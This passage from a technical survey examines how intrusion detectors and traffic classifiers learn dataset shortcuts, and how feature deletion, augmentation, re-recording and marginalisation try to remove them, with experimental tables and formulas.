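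### Deleting features by trial and error

ShortcutCatcher adds the missing test. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, start from the idea that a shortcut is important on the training data and harmful elsewhere. Their program therefore needs a second labelled dataset, the verification set, which comes from a different time or network and can be much smaller than the training set. It works like this:

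1. Train the model on the training set.
2. Rank the features by importance and take the top $k$, which is five in the main experiments.
3. Delete each of the $k$ features in turn, retrain the model without it, and measure accuracy on the verification set.
4. Permanently delete the feature whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
5. Return to step 1 with the remaining features.

The program can keep deleting features until none are left, even if every deletion in some round lowers accuracy. It then returns the feature set that performed best. The reported scores come from a third dataset, the check set, which the program doesn't use to make these choices.

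If $T_X$ is the time needed to rank the features and $T_g$ the time to train and evaluate the model once, the worst-case cost is

$$O\bigl(|F|\,(T_X + k\,T_g)\bigr).$$

In one experiment, the program ran for 86 rounds, so it made at most 430 trial deletions, and it finished in about two and a half hours. Trying every subset of 86 features would require $2^{86}$ evaluations.

Zhao and colleagues also tried $k=1$, which forces the program to delete the most important feature every time. On one dataset, macro-F1 stayed at 17.3% with $k=1$ but reached 30.9% with $k=3$. This is good evidence that importance alone is a poor guide to which features to delete.

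Their datasets are for traffic classification, which means identifying the kind of application or website that produced encrypted traffic. VPN covers six types of service, App-Time has 27 Android apps, App-Ver has 25, and TLS-120 has 120 websites. The researchers kept every header field that varied, including those already suspected of being shortcuts. They then tested a random forest on later traffic, and on later traffic altered to imitate a different network by changing the IP addresses and shifting the TCP timestamps. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

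| Dataset | Same period as training | Later traffic | Later traffic, after deletion | Imitated new network | Imitated new network, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | 88.0 | 11.0 | 43.7 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| App-Time | 75.6 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| App-Ver | 77.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| TLS-120 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The VPN result is the most dramatic. The original model scored 11.0% on later traffic, worse than the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six equally common classes. Deletion raised the score to 43.7%, still only half the benchmark score. Some of the improvement was possible without deletion. When the researchers also split the training data by time, so that they tuned the model on later flows than it had learned from, it scored 22.7% with no features deleted.

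In TLS-120, the effect of deleting IP addresses depended on the verification set. Deletion did not improve the score on later traffic from the same network, where the addresses still identified websites. Once the addresses changed, they became misleading, and deleting them doubled the score.

Two neural networks gave mixed results on the imitated new network. The simpler one improved from 2.6% to 15.8% on TLS-120 but stayed about the same on VPN (21.2% before, 21.1% after). The other, a larger pre-trained model for tabular data, improved from 4.9% to 26.5% on VPN.

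### The checksum nobody suspected

On App-Time, ShortcutCatcher deleted several TCP checksums early on, which led Zhao and colleagues to find a fault in the recording. The phones had used checksum offloading, where the operating system leaves the checksum for the network hardware to complete. The capture program recorded the packets before that happened, and every packet in a flow had the same checksum. The checksum therefore identified the flow. Because the apps had been recorded one after another, ranges of checksums corresponded to apps.

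This is the best argument for an automatic search, since people who delete features from a list of commonly suspected ones could easily miss a fault like this. But the program could find it because the researchers had recalculated the checksums when they replaced the addresses, so the fault was in the training set but not in the verification set. A verification set recorded on the same phones would have had the same fault, and deleting the checksums would not have looked worthwhile.

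The same difficulty affects the results for the imitated network more generally. Zhao and colleagues changed the addresses and timestamps, and the program then identified them as features that did not transfer, a circularity they acknowledge. The check set contains the same kind of alterations as the verification set, so it shows that the deletions work against that particular change, but a real second network would differ in many more ways.

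The search is also greedy, because it tests one deletion at a time. Suppose TTL and window size both identify the attacking machine. Deleting only one may change nothing, because the model can still use the other, and a small random fluctuation might lead the program to delete a behavioural feature first. The program continues after an unhelpful deletion, so it may eventually delete both shortcuts, but this isn't guaranteed.

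Even a small amount of labelled data can improve results. On App-Ver, 25 verification flows, one per app, raised the average score from 16.6% to 27.1%, although the result varied a lot with the choice of flows. Zhao and colleagues recommend four to ten flows per class.

They also tried two gentler treatments, adding noise to a suspect feature and permuting it (giving each flow the value from another flow). They report that deletion worked best but publish no figures for the comparison.

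### Looking for suspects in the data alone

BiasSeeker, a tool by Wang and colleagues, searches without a trained model. It extracts every packet's fields, measures how strongly each depends on the label, and produces a short list for a person to examine.

Mutual information by itself would produce a poor list, because it overrates fields with many values. If a field is different in every packet, knowing its value identifies the packet and therefore its label. The mutual information is then as high as possible, even though the field may be useless for new traffic. BiasSeeker uses adjusted mutual information instead:

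$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-I_0}{\max(H_{\text{field}},\,H_{\text{label}})-I_0}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the field and the label, $I_0$ is the mutual information expected when the labels are randomly shuffled, and the two $H$ terms are the entropy, or uncertainty, of the field and of the label. A score of 0 means the field does no better than chance, and 1 means the field and the label determine each other. For the field that is different in every packet, shuffling the labels doesn't change $I$, so the score is 0.

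The adjustment can hide a real shortcut. An exact capture time is also different in every packet, so it would score 0 even if every attack took place in the afternoon. Grouping the times into hours would reveal the pattern. BiasSeeker groups numerical fields only if their values are very unevenly distributed, so its findings depend partly on that rule. It also scores fields one at a time, so two flags that predict the label only in combination can each score 0. ShortcutCatcher's greedy search has a similar weakness.

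Wang and colleagues sort the suspects into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Why they are suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, the server name sent when an encrypted connection starts | They may directly reveal how the dataset's authors assigned labels |
| Relative artifacts | TCP timestamps, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | The starting value is specific to a host or session, but changes from packet to packet are informative |
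| Task-agnostic fields | TTL, window size, checksums | They reflect the network or the machine more than the activity |

To check the last category, they compared fields across two networks carrying the same apps, one fast and stable and the other slow and prone to packet loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.36 for the TCP window size, 0.53 for the TCP flags and 0.06 for the TCP length. A model that relies on window size could therefore fail because a connection is slow.

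They then tried three treatments. Zeroing replaces the field with zeros. Relative encoding replaces each value with its difference from the previous packet, so sequence numbers become amounts of data and timestamps become time gaps. Random masking gives the field random values but preserves relationships within a session where possible. For instance, it uses the same random address throughout a session, and it randomises the starting sequence number but keeps the later increments.

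### What the treatments did on malware traffic

Wang and colleagues tested these treatments on six datasets with NetMamba, a pre-trained traffic model, and with a decision tree. Two of the datasets, USTC-TFC2016 and Ransomware, concern malware. USTC-TFC2016 has 20 classes of benign and malicious traffic, and Ransomware has ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Treatment | USTC, NetMamba | USTC, tree | Ransomware, NetMamba | Ransomware, tree |
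|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 98.1 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Addresses and ports zeroed | 96.6 | 96.5 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Addresses and ports randomised | 97.3 | 96.8 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| TCP timestamps zeroed | 98.4 | 98.2 | 40.8 | 35.0 |
| TCP timestamps made relative | 98.1 | 97.9 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| TCP timestamps randomised | 98.3 | 98.0 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| TTL zeroed | 97.9 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| TTL randomised | 98.0 | 98.1 | 36.1 | 36.6 |

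Only addresses and ports made a clear difference. On the Ransomware set, they accounted for more than ten of the 39 points. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. Each run had only about 500 test flows from the Ransomware set, so sampling error alone would be over one point even after averaging three runs.

Of the three tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, malware classification showed the largest drop in AMI when they made timestamps relative, so the raw values were strongly linked to the label. Yet removing them hardly affected accuracy on USTC-TFC2016, probably because other fields carry the same information. Redundancy had a similar effect when Trustee's developers kept deleting header bits.

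Wang and colleagues say that removing identifiers noticeably lowered accuracy on all six datasets. Their figures support this for addresses and ports but not for server names, whose removal sometimes raised accuracy slightly. They also found that random masking lowered accuracy more on average than zeroing, because it adds noise. For addresses and ports, random masking was worse on the Ransomware set, but zeroing was worse on USTC-TFC2016.

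A more serious limitation is that the test flows came from the same recordings as the training flows. A drop in accuracy shows that a model had been using the field, but not that the treated model would do better on another network, which is the purpose of the treatment. ShortcutCatcher's experiments are more informative about performance on other networks, although their shifts are partly artificial.

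### Randomised fields in pre-trained models

Pre-trained traffic models learn general patterns from large unlabelled datasets before researchers fine-tune them for a task. They often read raw header bytes, which can expose them to every shortcut a header contains, so their developers have had to decide in advance how to handle those shortcuts.

In *TrafficFormer*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues perturb header fields that start from a random value. A TCP connection can begin at almost any sequence number, so a copy of the flow with a different starting number is just as valid and should have the same label. They create such copies for fine-tuning, so the perturbation is also a form of augmentation. A model that sees many starting values with the same label should be less likely to memorise any of them.

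*netFound* (2023) takes a stricter approach. Its model receives the direction of each packet but not the payload or endpoint addresses, and its developers can exclude other fields that are known to leak information. They accept losing some information to guarantee that the model cannot exploit the excluded fields directly. However, a proxy feature can still carry the same information.

The timing of the randomisation also matters. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that randomising addresses only at test time made performance drop substantially. This is a good way to find out whether a trained model depends on addresses, but it doesn't remove the dependence. To make a model independent of a field, developers have to alter that field during training. The developers in this case chose to set the addresses to zero.

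### What each treatment keeps and what it destroys

Deleting a field also removes any real evidence in it. This loss is usually small for TTL but harder to judge for window size, because some denial-of-service attacks advertise a tiny window to keep a server waiting. Zeroing a field during both training and use has the same effect as deletion and suits models that expect every field in a fixed position.

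Relative encoding records how a value changes within a flow and discards its starting point, so it suits timestamps and sequence numbers. It may still leave some identifying information, because operating systems can advance their timestamp clocks at different rates. It cannot help with a TTL that stays constant throughout a flow, since every difference would be zero.

If a developer replaces the attacking machine's address with the same random substitute throughout the training data, the detector can learn the substitute as a shortcut instead. Using a new substitute for every flow removes the shortcut, but also removes any sign that 500 short connections came from one scanning machine. One solution is to count each machine's connections and distinct ports before removing its address. The developer must also recalculate the checksums after changing addresses, because the old values contain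 information about the original ones.

The two-feature example can illustrate a less obvious weakness of partial noise. Suppose a developer replaces the shortcut $S$ with a coin flip in a fraction $r$ of the training flows. Among malicious flows, $S$ is then 1 with probability $0.95(1-r)+0.5r$. At $r=1/3$ this equals 0.80, and the shortcut has the same weight as the behavioural feature $B$. With more noise, the classifier follows $B$ whenever the two disagree, which seems to solve the problem.

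At $r=1/2$, however, the shortcut still has a weight of $\ln(0.725/0.275)=0.97$, compared with 1.39 for $B$. The log-odds are 2.36 when both features are 1, and 0.42 when only $B$ is. An operator who wants fewer false alarms might set the threshold at 2, so that the detector raises an alarm only when both features are 1. On traffic like the original recording, this reduces the false-positive rate from 20% to 1% and still catches 76% of attacks. But the detector now misses every attack with $S$ at 0. Noise that looks sufficient at one threshold can therefore leave the detector unable to raise an alarm without the shortcut at another, and real networks need strict thresholds. Deletion avoids this problem as long as no proxy for $S$ remains.

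### From traffic classification to intrusion detection

ShortcutCatcher and BiasSeeker were designed mainly for traffic classification, but little in either method is specific to that task. ShortcutCatcher's search works with any model, features and labels, and an intrusion detector may use the same header fields, although the practical difficulties differ.

The verification set is the main difficulty. Ten labelled flows per app are easy to collect because anyone can open the app, but successful attacks on a particular company may be very rare, so the operator would probably have to stage some. If the operator's test machine and the original laboratory's machine both run Kali Linux, a system popular for security testing, they will have the same default TTL. TTL would then predict the label in both datasets, and the search would be unlikely to delete it. To avoid this, the staged attacks need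 to come from varied machines.

The search would also need to be guided by a measure other than accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues used. If a deletion raised recall from 60% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy on a verification set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows would rise from about 80% to 94.5%. The search would keep the deletion, even though the operator would get ten times as many false alarms. A better criterion would be recall at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, which requires thousands of benign flows to measure.

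Finally, an app normally has no reason to disguise its traffic, whereas an attacker may well manipulate the features that survive deletion.

The direct evidence from intrusion detection is modest. Deleting features improved Kılıç and Şengül's random forest, but it stayed far below a usable level. Roy and Minu found that deleting host identifiers alone changed little, but deleting ports and protocol fields as well raised macro-F1 from about 88% to 93% on unseen capture sessions. However, this broader deletion reduced recall from 27.78% to zero for DNS beaconing, in which an infected device sends its controller occasional messages that look like ordinary name lookups.

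## Does adding more varied training data help?

Unlike deletion, augmentation keeps the suspect feature in the model's input and adds training flows in which its accidental values vary, so that they stop predicting the label. This works only if those values vary independently of the label and the added flows are still labeled correctly.

The two-feature example shows why both conditions matter. Recording ten times as much traffic in the same laboratory would leave the weight of the shortcut $S$ at 2.94. Copying every flow and flipping $S$ in the copy would reduce that weight to zero, because $S$ would then be 1 for half the flows in each class. If the behavioural feature $B$ were also flipped in the copies, its weight would fall to zero too. The training data would then contain port scans labelled malicious despite having no rapid series of connections.

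Developers often add copies of flows with random values of $S$ but keep the originals, which leaves part of the shortcut in place. Adding one random copy of every flow has the same effect as randomising $S$ in half of the flows, and even with nine copies of each, $S$ still has a weight of 0.18.

Some fields are easy to vary safely, such as the starting sequence numbers, which TrafficFormer randomises. Packet sizes and timing are harder to vary safely because they reflect both the attack and the laboratory setup.

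### Mixing two flows by frequency

Yan and colleagues augment sequences such as a flow's packet sizes or the gaps between packets. They assume that the overall trend of a sequence reflects what the flow does, while rapid changes from one packet to the next are less reliable. A lost packet, for example, disturbs a few values but barely affects the trend.

The discrete Fourier transform separates the two by rewriting a sequence $x$ of $N$ values as a sum of waves:

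$$X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

$X[0]$ is the sum of all the values. $X[1]$ gives the size and position of a wave that completes one cycle over the sequence, $X[2]$ does the same for two cycles, and so on up to $\lfloor N/2\rfloor$. The remaining components mirror these, and an inverse transform recovers the original sequence.

To mix two flows, the program picks a ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It keeps the first $l=\lfloor\lfloor N/2\rfloor\lambda\rfloor$ components of flow 1, takes the higher ones from flow 2, and applies the inverse transform.

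This invented example has six packets and $\lambda=2/3$, so $l=2$. The mix keeps the total and the slowest wave of flow 1. At this length, each value in the low-frequency part is half the packet's own size, plus a third of each neighbour's, minus a sixth of the size three places away, with the ends of the sequence joined in a ring. The high-frequency part is the remainder.

| Size in bytes | Packet 1 | Packet 2 | Packet 3 | Packet 4 | Packet 5 | Packet 6 |
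|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow 1 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| Low-frequency part of flow 1 | 190 | −20 | 190 | 610 | 820 | 610 |
| Flow 2 | 120 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 600 | 540 |
| High-frequency part of flow 2 | −50 | 30 | −20 | 30 | −50 | 60 |
| Frequency mix | 140 | 10 | 170 | 640 | 770 | 670 |
| Plain average, weighted 2 to 1 | 80 | 140 | 100 | 580 | 800 | 580 |

Flow 1 opens much like the botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017, which is recognizable by its first three packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes. The frequency mix still has small packets followed by large ones and still totals 2,400 bytes, but it no longer has the peak at the second packet. The last row shows Mixup, an older technique that averages two flows packet by packet and leaves a weaker version of the peak. However, the frequency mix contains a 10-byte packet, which is impossible in real traffic because an IP header alone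 takes at least 20 bytes.

Yan and colleagues show that every frequency mix has the form

$$x = A\,x_1+(I-A)\,x_2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ depends only on $N$ and $l$. In the example, each row of $A$ contains the weights $1/2$, $1/3$, $0$, $-1/6$, $0$ and $1/3$ in rotation. Mixup is the special case in which $A$ simply multiplies every value by $\lambda$.

### Three faults and their remedies

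Earlier researchers used frequency mixing for audio and forecasting. Yan and colleagues found three reasons it is poorly suited to network traffic, and changed the method to address each.

Laboratory attack flows are often nearly identical, so mixing them produces more flows of the same kind. Yan and colleagues therefore disturb the flows slightly before mixing them. They pick 20% of the positions in a sequence and move those packets by up to two places. They then pick positions again and add random noise whose standard deviation is 2% of the sequence's. For flow 1 above, the noise has a standard deviation of about six bytes.

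The original method also gives mixed flows inaccurate labels. If flow 1 is malicious and flow 2 benign, it labels the mix "malicious" to the degree $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ is the share of frequency components taken from flow 1, and the model receives packet sizes. In the example, $\lambda$ is 2/3, but each packet of flow 1 contributes only half its size to the same position in the mix. Yan and colleagues use Mixup whenever the labels differ, averaging the flows and the labels in the same proportion. They use frequency mixing only within a class, where the label needs no adjustment.

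Finally, a single transform of a whole flow doesn't capture well how the flow changes over time. If a flow begins with a short exchange and continues with a long download, one set of waves has to represent both. Yan and colleagues therefore split each sequence of 100 packets into windows of ten and mix each window separately.

They also offer a proof that mixing flows within a class rarely makes a label false. The proof assumes that exchanging the high frequencies of two flows in the same class hardly changes the probability of each label, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Their preliminary experiment supports the claim better. They trained one neural network on only the lower half of the frequencies and another on only the upper half. On unfamiliar traffic, the low-frequency network always did better than the other, and about as well as a network trained on all the frequencies.

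Some shortcuts are low-frequency, and mixing preserves them. Because $X[0]$ is the sum of a sequence, a mix of two attack flows always has the total of one of them, apart from the small noise. Packet sizes add up to the number of bytes, and the gaps between packets add up to the duration. The 11,595-byte replies in CIC-IDS2017 would remain, and so would the durations of over 500 seconds that Yan and colleagues found in the malicious flows of CIC-DoH. Mixing between classes does not help either, because a duration halfway between the two classes gets a label halfway between them.

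The method is also unsuitable for categorical features such as the protocol. Before testing the LUCID detector on CIC-DoH, Yan and colleagues deleted its three known shortcut features instead of relying on the method to handle them.

### Results on unfamiliar traffic

Yan and colleagues tested ten models on six pairs of training and test sets. Three of the models were general-purpose neural networks and seven were designed for network traffic. Three of the pairs recombined CIC-DoH so that the test set had different browsers, name servers or tunnelling tools from the training set. Another pair used CIC-IDS2017 for training and web attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for testing. The last two pairs came from real networks, with training and test data recorded a week apart in the public MAWILab recordings and eleven weeks apart in a private collection.

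The table shows some of the larger improvements, along with a more typical result from the private network.

| Model and test | F1 before | F1 after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, new browser and tools | 0.743 | 0.953 | 0.18% | 1.71% |
| Transformer, new name servers and tool | 0.569 | 0.914 | 0.39% | 1.11% |
| TMWF, different laboratory network | 0 | 0.496 | not meaningful | 1.83% |
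| Whisper, private network | 0.255 | 0.634 | 10.52% | 5.16% |
| SmartDetector, private network | 0.774 | 0.816 | 9.06% | 9.91% |

The method usually beat the six alternatives, which included random noise, shuffling, masking, Mixup and the unmodified frequency mixing. For the Transformer, the next best reached 0.801. The margin was sometimes small. The method raised an LSTM's score on new name servers from 0.387 to 0.918, but a simpler mixing method reached 0.904.

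These F1 scores overstate the method's benefit because attacks are common in the test sets. The first row of the table implies that recall rose from about 60% to 97%, but the false-positive rate rose almost tenfold. If one flow in a thousand were an attack, about a quarter of the original detector's alarms would be real, compared with only about 5% of the augmented detector's. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also recall. On this test, the original LSTM caught slightly more attacks than the augmented one at false-positive rates below about 0.1%, and the same was true of the Transformer below about 0.5%. Yan and colleagues consider higher rates often acceptable, but Axelsson's small installation needed a rate of about 0.001%.

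The gains on real networks were mostly modest. The LSTM improved from 0.750 to 0.762 on the private network, and a simple convolutional network became slightly worse on both real networks. On the private network, the augmented detectors were sometimes slightly better at very low false-positive rates. On traffic like the training data, augmentation often lowered F1 by less than three points, but by more for some models.

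Yan and colleagues also removed one remedy at a time. Restoring the old label mixing typically lowered F1 the most, which supports their diagnosis. Removing the windows often raised the false-positive rate sharply. They did not test evasion, but they suggest their method might offer some protection because it resembles adversarial training.

### Imitating what networks do to traffic

Developers can also simulate how a network changes flows, instead of mixing flows together. In *A multimodal and perturbation-aware learning approach for robust traffic classification*, Guarino, Bovenzi and colleagues did this for a model that identifies apps. The model reads the first 576 bytes of content and the size, direction, timing and TCP window size of the first ten packets.

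Their transformations include:

- **Time jitter:** random delays between packets, which can differ by direction.
- **Retransmission:** packets that the sender has to send again, with the loss either before or after the monitoring point.
- **Partial visibility:** a monitor that misses the start of a flow, or sees only one direction of it.

Without augmentation, jitter made little difference, but F1 fell by up to 81% on one of the three datasets when the monitor missed just the first two packets. With augmentation, it fell by less than 15%. The unaugmented model may have relied heavily on the server's name, which the opening packets of encrypted connections often reveal in plain text. On another dataset, when 30% of packets had to be retransmitted because of losses before the monitor, augmentation reduced the drop in F1 from 22% to 1%.

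Guarino and colleagues compared two ways of using the altered flows. The simple way is to add them to the training set with their original labels. The other is contrastive learning, which trains the model's internal representation directly. The program makes two altered versions of each flow, with representations $z_i$ and $z_j$, and minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\beta}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s(z_i,z_k)/\beta}},$$

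where $s$ measures similarity and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is low when the two versions resemble each other more than they resemble any other flow in the batch.

This self-supervised form needs no labels, but it also pushes apart different flows from the same app. It brought little improvement, sometimes lowered accuracy, and on one dataset took about 80 times as long to train as the ordinary model. A supervised form, which treats all flows from the same app as similar, did better. When combined with ordinary augmentation in the final training phase, it was about as robust as using augmentation throughout. Ordinary augmentation is more practical because it achieved similar results with much less computation.

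The results apply to the effects that Guarino and colleagues simulated in training. Their test flows came from the same collections as the training flows and went through the same kinds of transformation. None of the transformations changes a packet's TCP window size, so a model that identified a laboratory machine by that number could still do so. Hiding packets might weaken a shortcut in the opening bytes, but only because some training flows no longer contain those bytes.

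*Rosetta* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2023) altered sequences of packet sizes to imitate the effects of TCP in different networks, and used self-supervised learning to make the model's representation stable under those changes. According to Guarino and colleagues, Xie, Cao and colleagues tested it by replaying traffic between hosts in different locations, which is stronger evidence than a simulation of the same effects.

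Rosetta did less well in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. It did best in a few cases, but it reduced the F1 of one model, TMWF, from 0.832 to 0.608 on the test with a new browser and new tunnelling tools. A likely reason is that Rosetta prepares a model for changes in the network carrying the traffic, while this test changed the programs that produced the traffic.

### Recording new traffic after each shortcut

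*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) varies how the traffic is recorded. Its platform, netUnicorn, runs a scripted experiment on many machines in different networks, so changing the data often takes only a few lines of code. The paper applies it to detecting password guessing against a web service. The training traffic came from a campus network with more than 40 small computers, and the test traffic from machines rented from three cloud companies.

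All four models scored 1.0 on the first campus recording but did badly on the cloud traffic. The researchers made a second recording with a more varied set of machines to remove the TTL shortcut. A window-size shortcut appeared next, so for the third recording they made the guessing tool open a separate connection for every attempt and increased the amount and variety of benign traffic. The table gives the F1 score on the cloud traffic.

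| Training data | Multilayer perceptron | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| More varied machines | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Changed attack tool, more varied benign traffic | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Scores on the campus data fell to between 0.88 and 0.97. A developer who looked only at those scores would have preferred the first recording.

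Fixing TTL alone brought little improvement because a second shortcut was still available. The large gain came with the third recording, for which the researchers also added benign traffic and altered the attack. Those changes, rather than the loss of the window-size shortcut, may explain some of the gain.

They also tried two easier alternatives. Doubling the first recording with more of the same traffic produced scores of 0.51 to 0.57, no better than before. Adding noise to the suspect feature produced 0.66 to 0.68 on the first recording and 0.72 to 0.83 on the second. This was a weak test of noise because they changed TTL by at most one and window size by at most five. Changes this small can hide a difference of one hop but not a difference between operating systems.

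Deleting the suspect feature compared better with adding new data than the researchers' summary suggests. Without that feature in the second recording, the multilayer perceptron scored 0.91 and TabNet 0.89, close to the results with new data. The two tree-based models scored only 0.58 and 0.63. A developer using a neural network might reasonably try deletion before making another recording.

### What synthetic variation cannot supply

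Developers can only randomise the accidental details they know about, and nobody would have thought to vary the unfinished checksums that ShortcutCatcher exposed. Recording new traffic on different equipment can change such details even if nobody has noticed them, although it may also introduce new ones.

Events in a real network also change the traffic that follows. If a request gets lost, for example, the server's reply comes late and the sender may slow down. Guarino and colleagues left the reply times unchanged when they simulated a lost request, partly to avoid inventing timings. *In Search of netUnicorn* argues that such interactions between protocols are the main reason to collect data inside a working network.

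New attack behaviour is even harder to synthesise. When the netUnicorn researchers tested models trained on traffic from one password-guessing tool, Patator, against another, Hydra, the average F1 fell to about 0.85 because the models missed more attacks. Retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both tools raised it to 0.93, but the test used Hydra again, so it is unknown how the retrained models would handle a third tool. Mixing two Patator flows would produce more Patator-like traffic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when new flows differ greatly from the training traffic, particularly in their low frequencies.

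Synthetic flows can even introduce a new shortcut. Suppose a developer has too few attack examples and creates more by averaging pairs of rows in a table of flow statistics. One flow has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, a mean of 100 bytes per packet. Another has 2 packets and 1,800 bytes, a mean of 900. Their average has 6 packets, 1,400 bytes and a mean of 500, but 1,400 divided by 6 is about 233. No real flow has such inconsistent statistics. If all the synthetic flows are attacks, a model can learn to treat the inconsistency as a sign of an attack, although real attacks don't have it.

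The netUnicorn paper tested SYMPROD, a method that balances the classes by interpolating between samples. On the first recording, TabNet's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.41. The paper did not establish why, so this artefact is only one possible explanation. On the third recording, all four models scored about the same as before, at 0.93 to 0.96. Developers can reduce the risk by creating synthetic flows for both classes at the same rate and by recalculating dependent statistics, such as the mean packet size, from the altered packets.

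## What does it mean to average a shortcut away?

Deletion, perturbation and augmentation all change what a detector learns, but marginalisation can leave a trained detector unchanged and alter how an operator computes its scores. For each flow, a program replaces the suspected shortcut $S$ with other values it might have had, keeps the remaining features $B$, and averages the model's predictions. The observed value of $S$ then has no effect on the result. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an input is called test-time augmentation in machine learning, and it can improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

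No published study appears to have used such an average to remove a shortcut from an intrusion detector. The case for it rests on mathematics and on results from other fields.

### Two sets of weights

Let $f(b,s)$ be the model's probability that a flow with $B=b$ and $S=s$ is malicious. One option is to weight each value of $S$ by how common it is overall:

$$f_{\text{overall}}(b)=\sum_s f(b,s)\,P(S=s).$$

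The other is to weight it by how common it is among flows with the same $B$:

$$f_{\text{given }B}(b)=\sum_s f(b,s)\,P(S=s\mid B=b).$$

If the model has learned the training probabilities exactly, then by the law of total probability the second sum equals $P(Y=1\mid B=b)$, the prediction from $B$ alone. Deleting $S$ and retraining would ideally give the same prediction, but the first sum generally gives a different one.

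In the two-feature example, $S$ is 1 in half of all flows, so the overall weights are equal. But $S$ is 1 in 77% of flows with $B=1$, because most of those flows are malicious and most malicious flows have $S=1$.

| Flow | Score if $S=1$ | Score if $S=0$ | Average with overall weights | Average with weights given $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B=1$ | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| $B=0$ | 0.826 | 0.013 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

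With a threshold of 0.5, both averages flag every flow with $B=1$ and no others. Both therefore catch 80% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 20%, whatever happens to $S$. But only the second is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequency of attacks, which is 80% among flows with $B=1$. At a threshold of 0.7, the first would raise no alarms.

Suppose that $S$ adds nothing to $B$ in deployment, an assumption that *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes about spurious features in a different branch of machine learning. Then no detector can do better in deployment than one that predicts correctly from $B$ alone. This favours the second average, provided that $B$ means the same on the new network.

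The equal-weight average can also be repaired by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that averaging over one feature recovers another's contribution, up to a constant, when the model adds the two. In the example, the features' contributions add in log-odds but not in probabilities. For $B=1$ the log-odds are $1.39+2.94$ or $1.39-2.94$, depending on $S$, and their average is 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. The constant is zero here only because the two values of $S$ are equally common and have opposite effects.

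### The same choice in model explanation and insurance

Researchers who explain models have argued over these weights for years, because tools such as SHAP must estimate what a model would output without some of its features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Some insert default values, some use one of the two averages, and some retrain the model.

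Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the overall weights. They consider a model that outputs its first feature and ignores a second, which always has the same value as the first. Averaging the model's output over the first feature given the second produces a result equal to the second feature, so the ignored feature looks important. With the overall weights, the average is one half whatever the second feature's value.

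A similar thing happens to a detector that has learned only the shortcut and outputs 1 when $S$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. Averaging given $B$ produces scores of 0.77 and 0.23, which look like those of a working behavioural detector, but the model never used $B$ and all the information comes from the weights. The overall average is 0.5 for every flow, which correctly shows that nothing useful remains once $S$ is gone. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also favours the overall weights when the aim is to explain the model itself. A developer who wants to know what a detector has learned should use them, even if the other average gives better scores.

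Insurance pricing has a closer parallel, because insurers may have to ignore a customer's sex even when it predicts claims. Leaving sex out of the model amounts to averaging the prices for each sex, weighted by how likely each sex is given the customer's other details. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out that this price implicitly infers the customer's sex from those details. Lindholm and colleagues proposed using the same weights for every customer instead. The weights usually come from the whole population, though an insurer can choose them so that prices are unbiased overall.

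In a detector, the similar concern is that $B$ contains clues to the laboratory machine. Using the same weights for every flow keeps those clues about $S$ from affecting the weights, but the model may still respond to a proxy for $S$. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two prices are equal when sex adds nothing to a prediction based on the other details. The same condition in a detector would mean there was no shortcut to remove.

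### Back-door adjustment

The overall average has the same form as a formula from causal inference, which is probably why papers on shortcuts so often mention causation. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. A back-door path between $B$ and the label $Y$ is one that starts with an arrow pointing into $B$, such as $B \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$. It can make the two related even if $B$ has no influence on $Y$. Back-door adjustment removes this contribution:

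$$P(Y\mid do(B=b))=\sum_s P(Y\mid B=b,S=s)\,P(S=s).$$

The notation $do(B=b)$ means setting $B$ to $b$, rather than observing that value. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, derive the formula from three facts. Setting $B$ doesn't change how common each value of $S$ is, or how $Y$ depends on $B$ and $S$ together. It also makes $S$ independent of $B$, so $P(S=s)$ replaces $P(S=s\mid B=b)$.

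The result is a causal effect only if $S$ blocks every back-door path and is not an effect of $B$. Every value of $S$ must also occur with every value of $B$, because the first factor cannot be estimated for a combination that never appears in the data.

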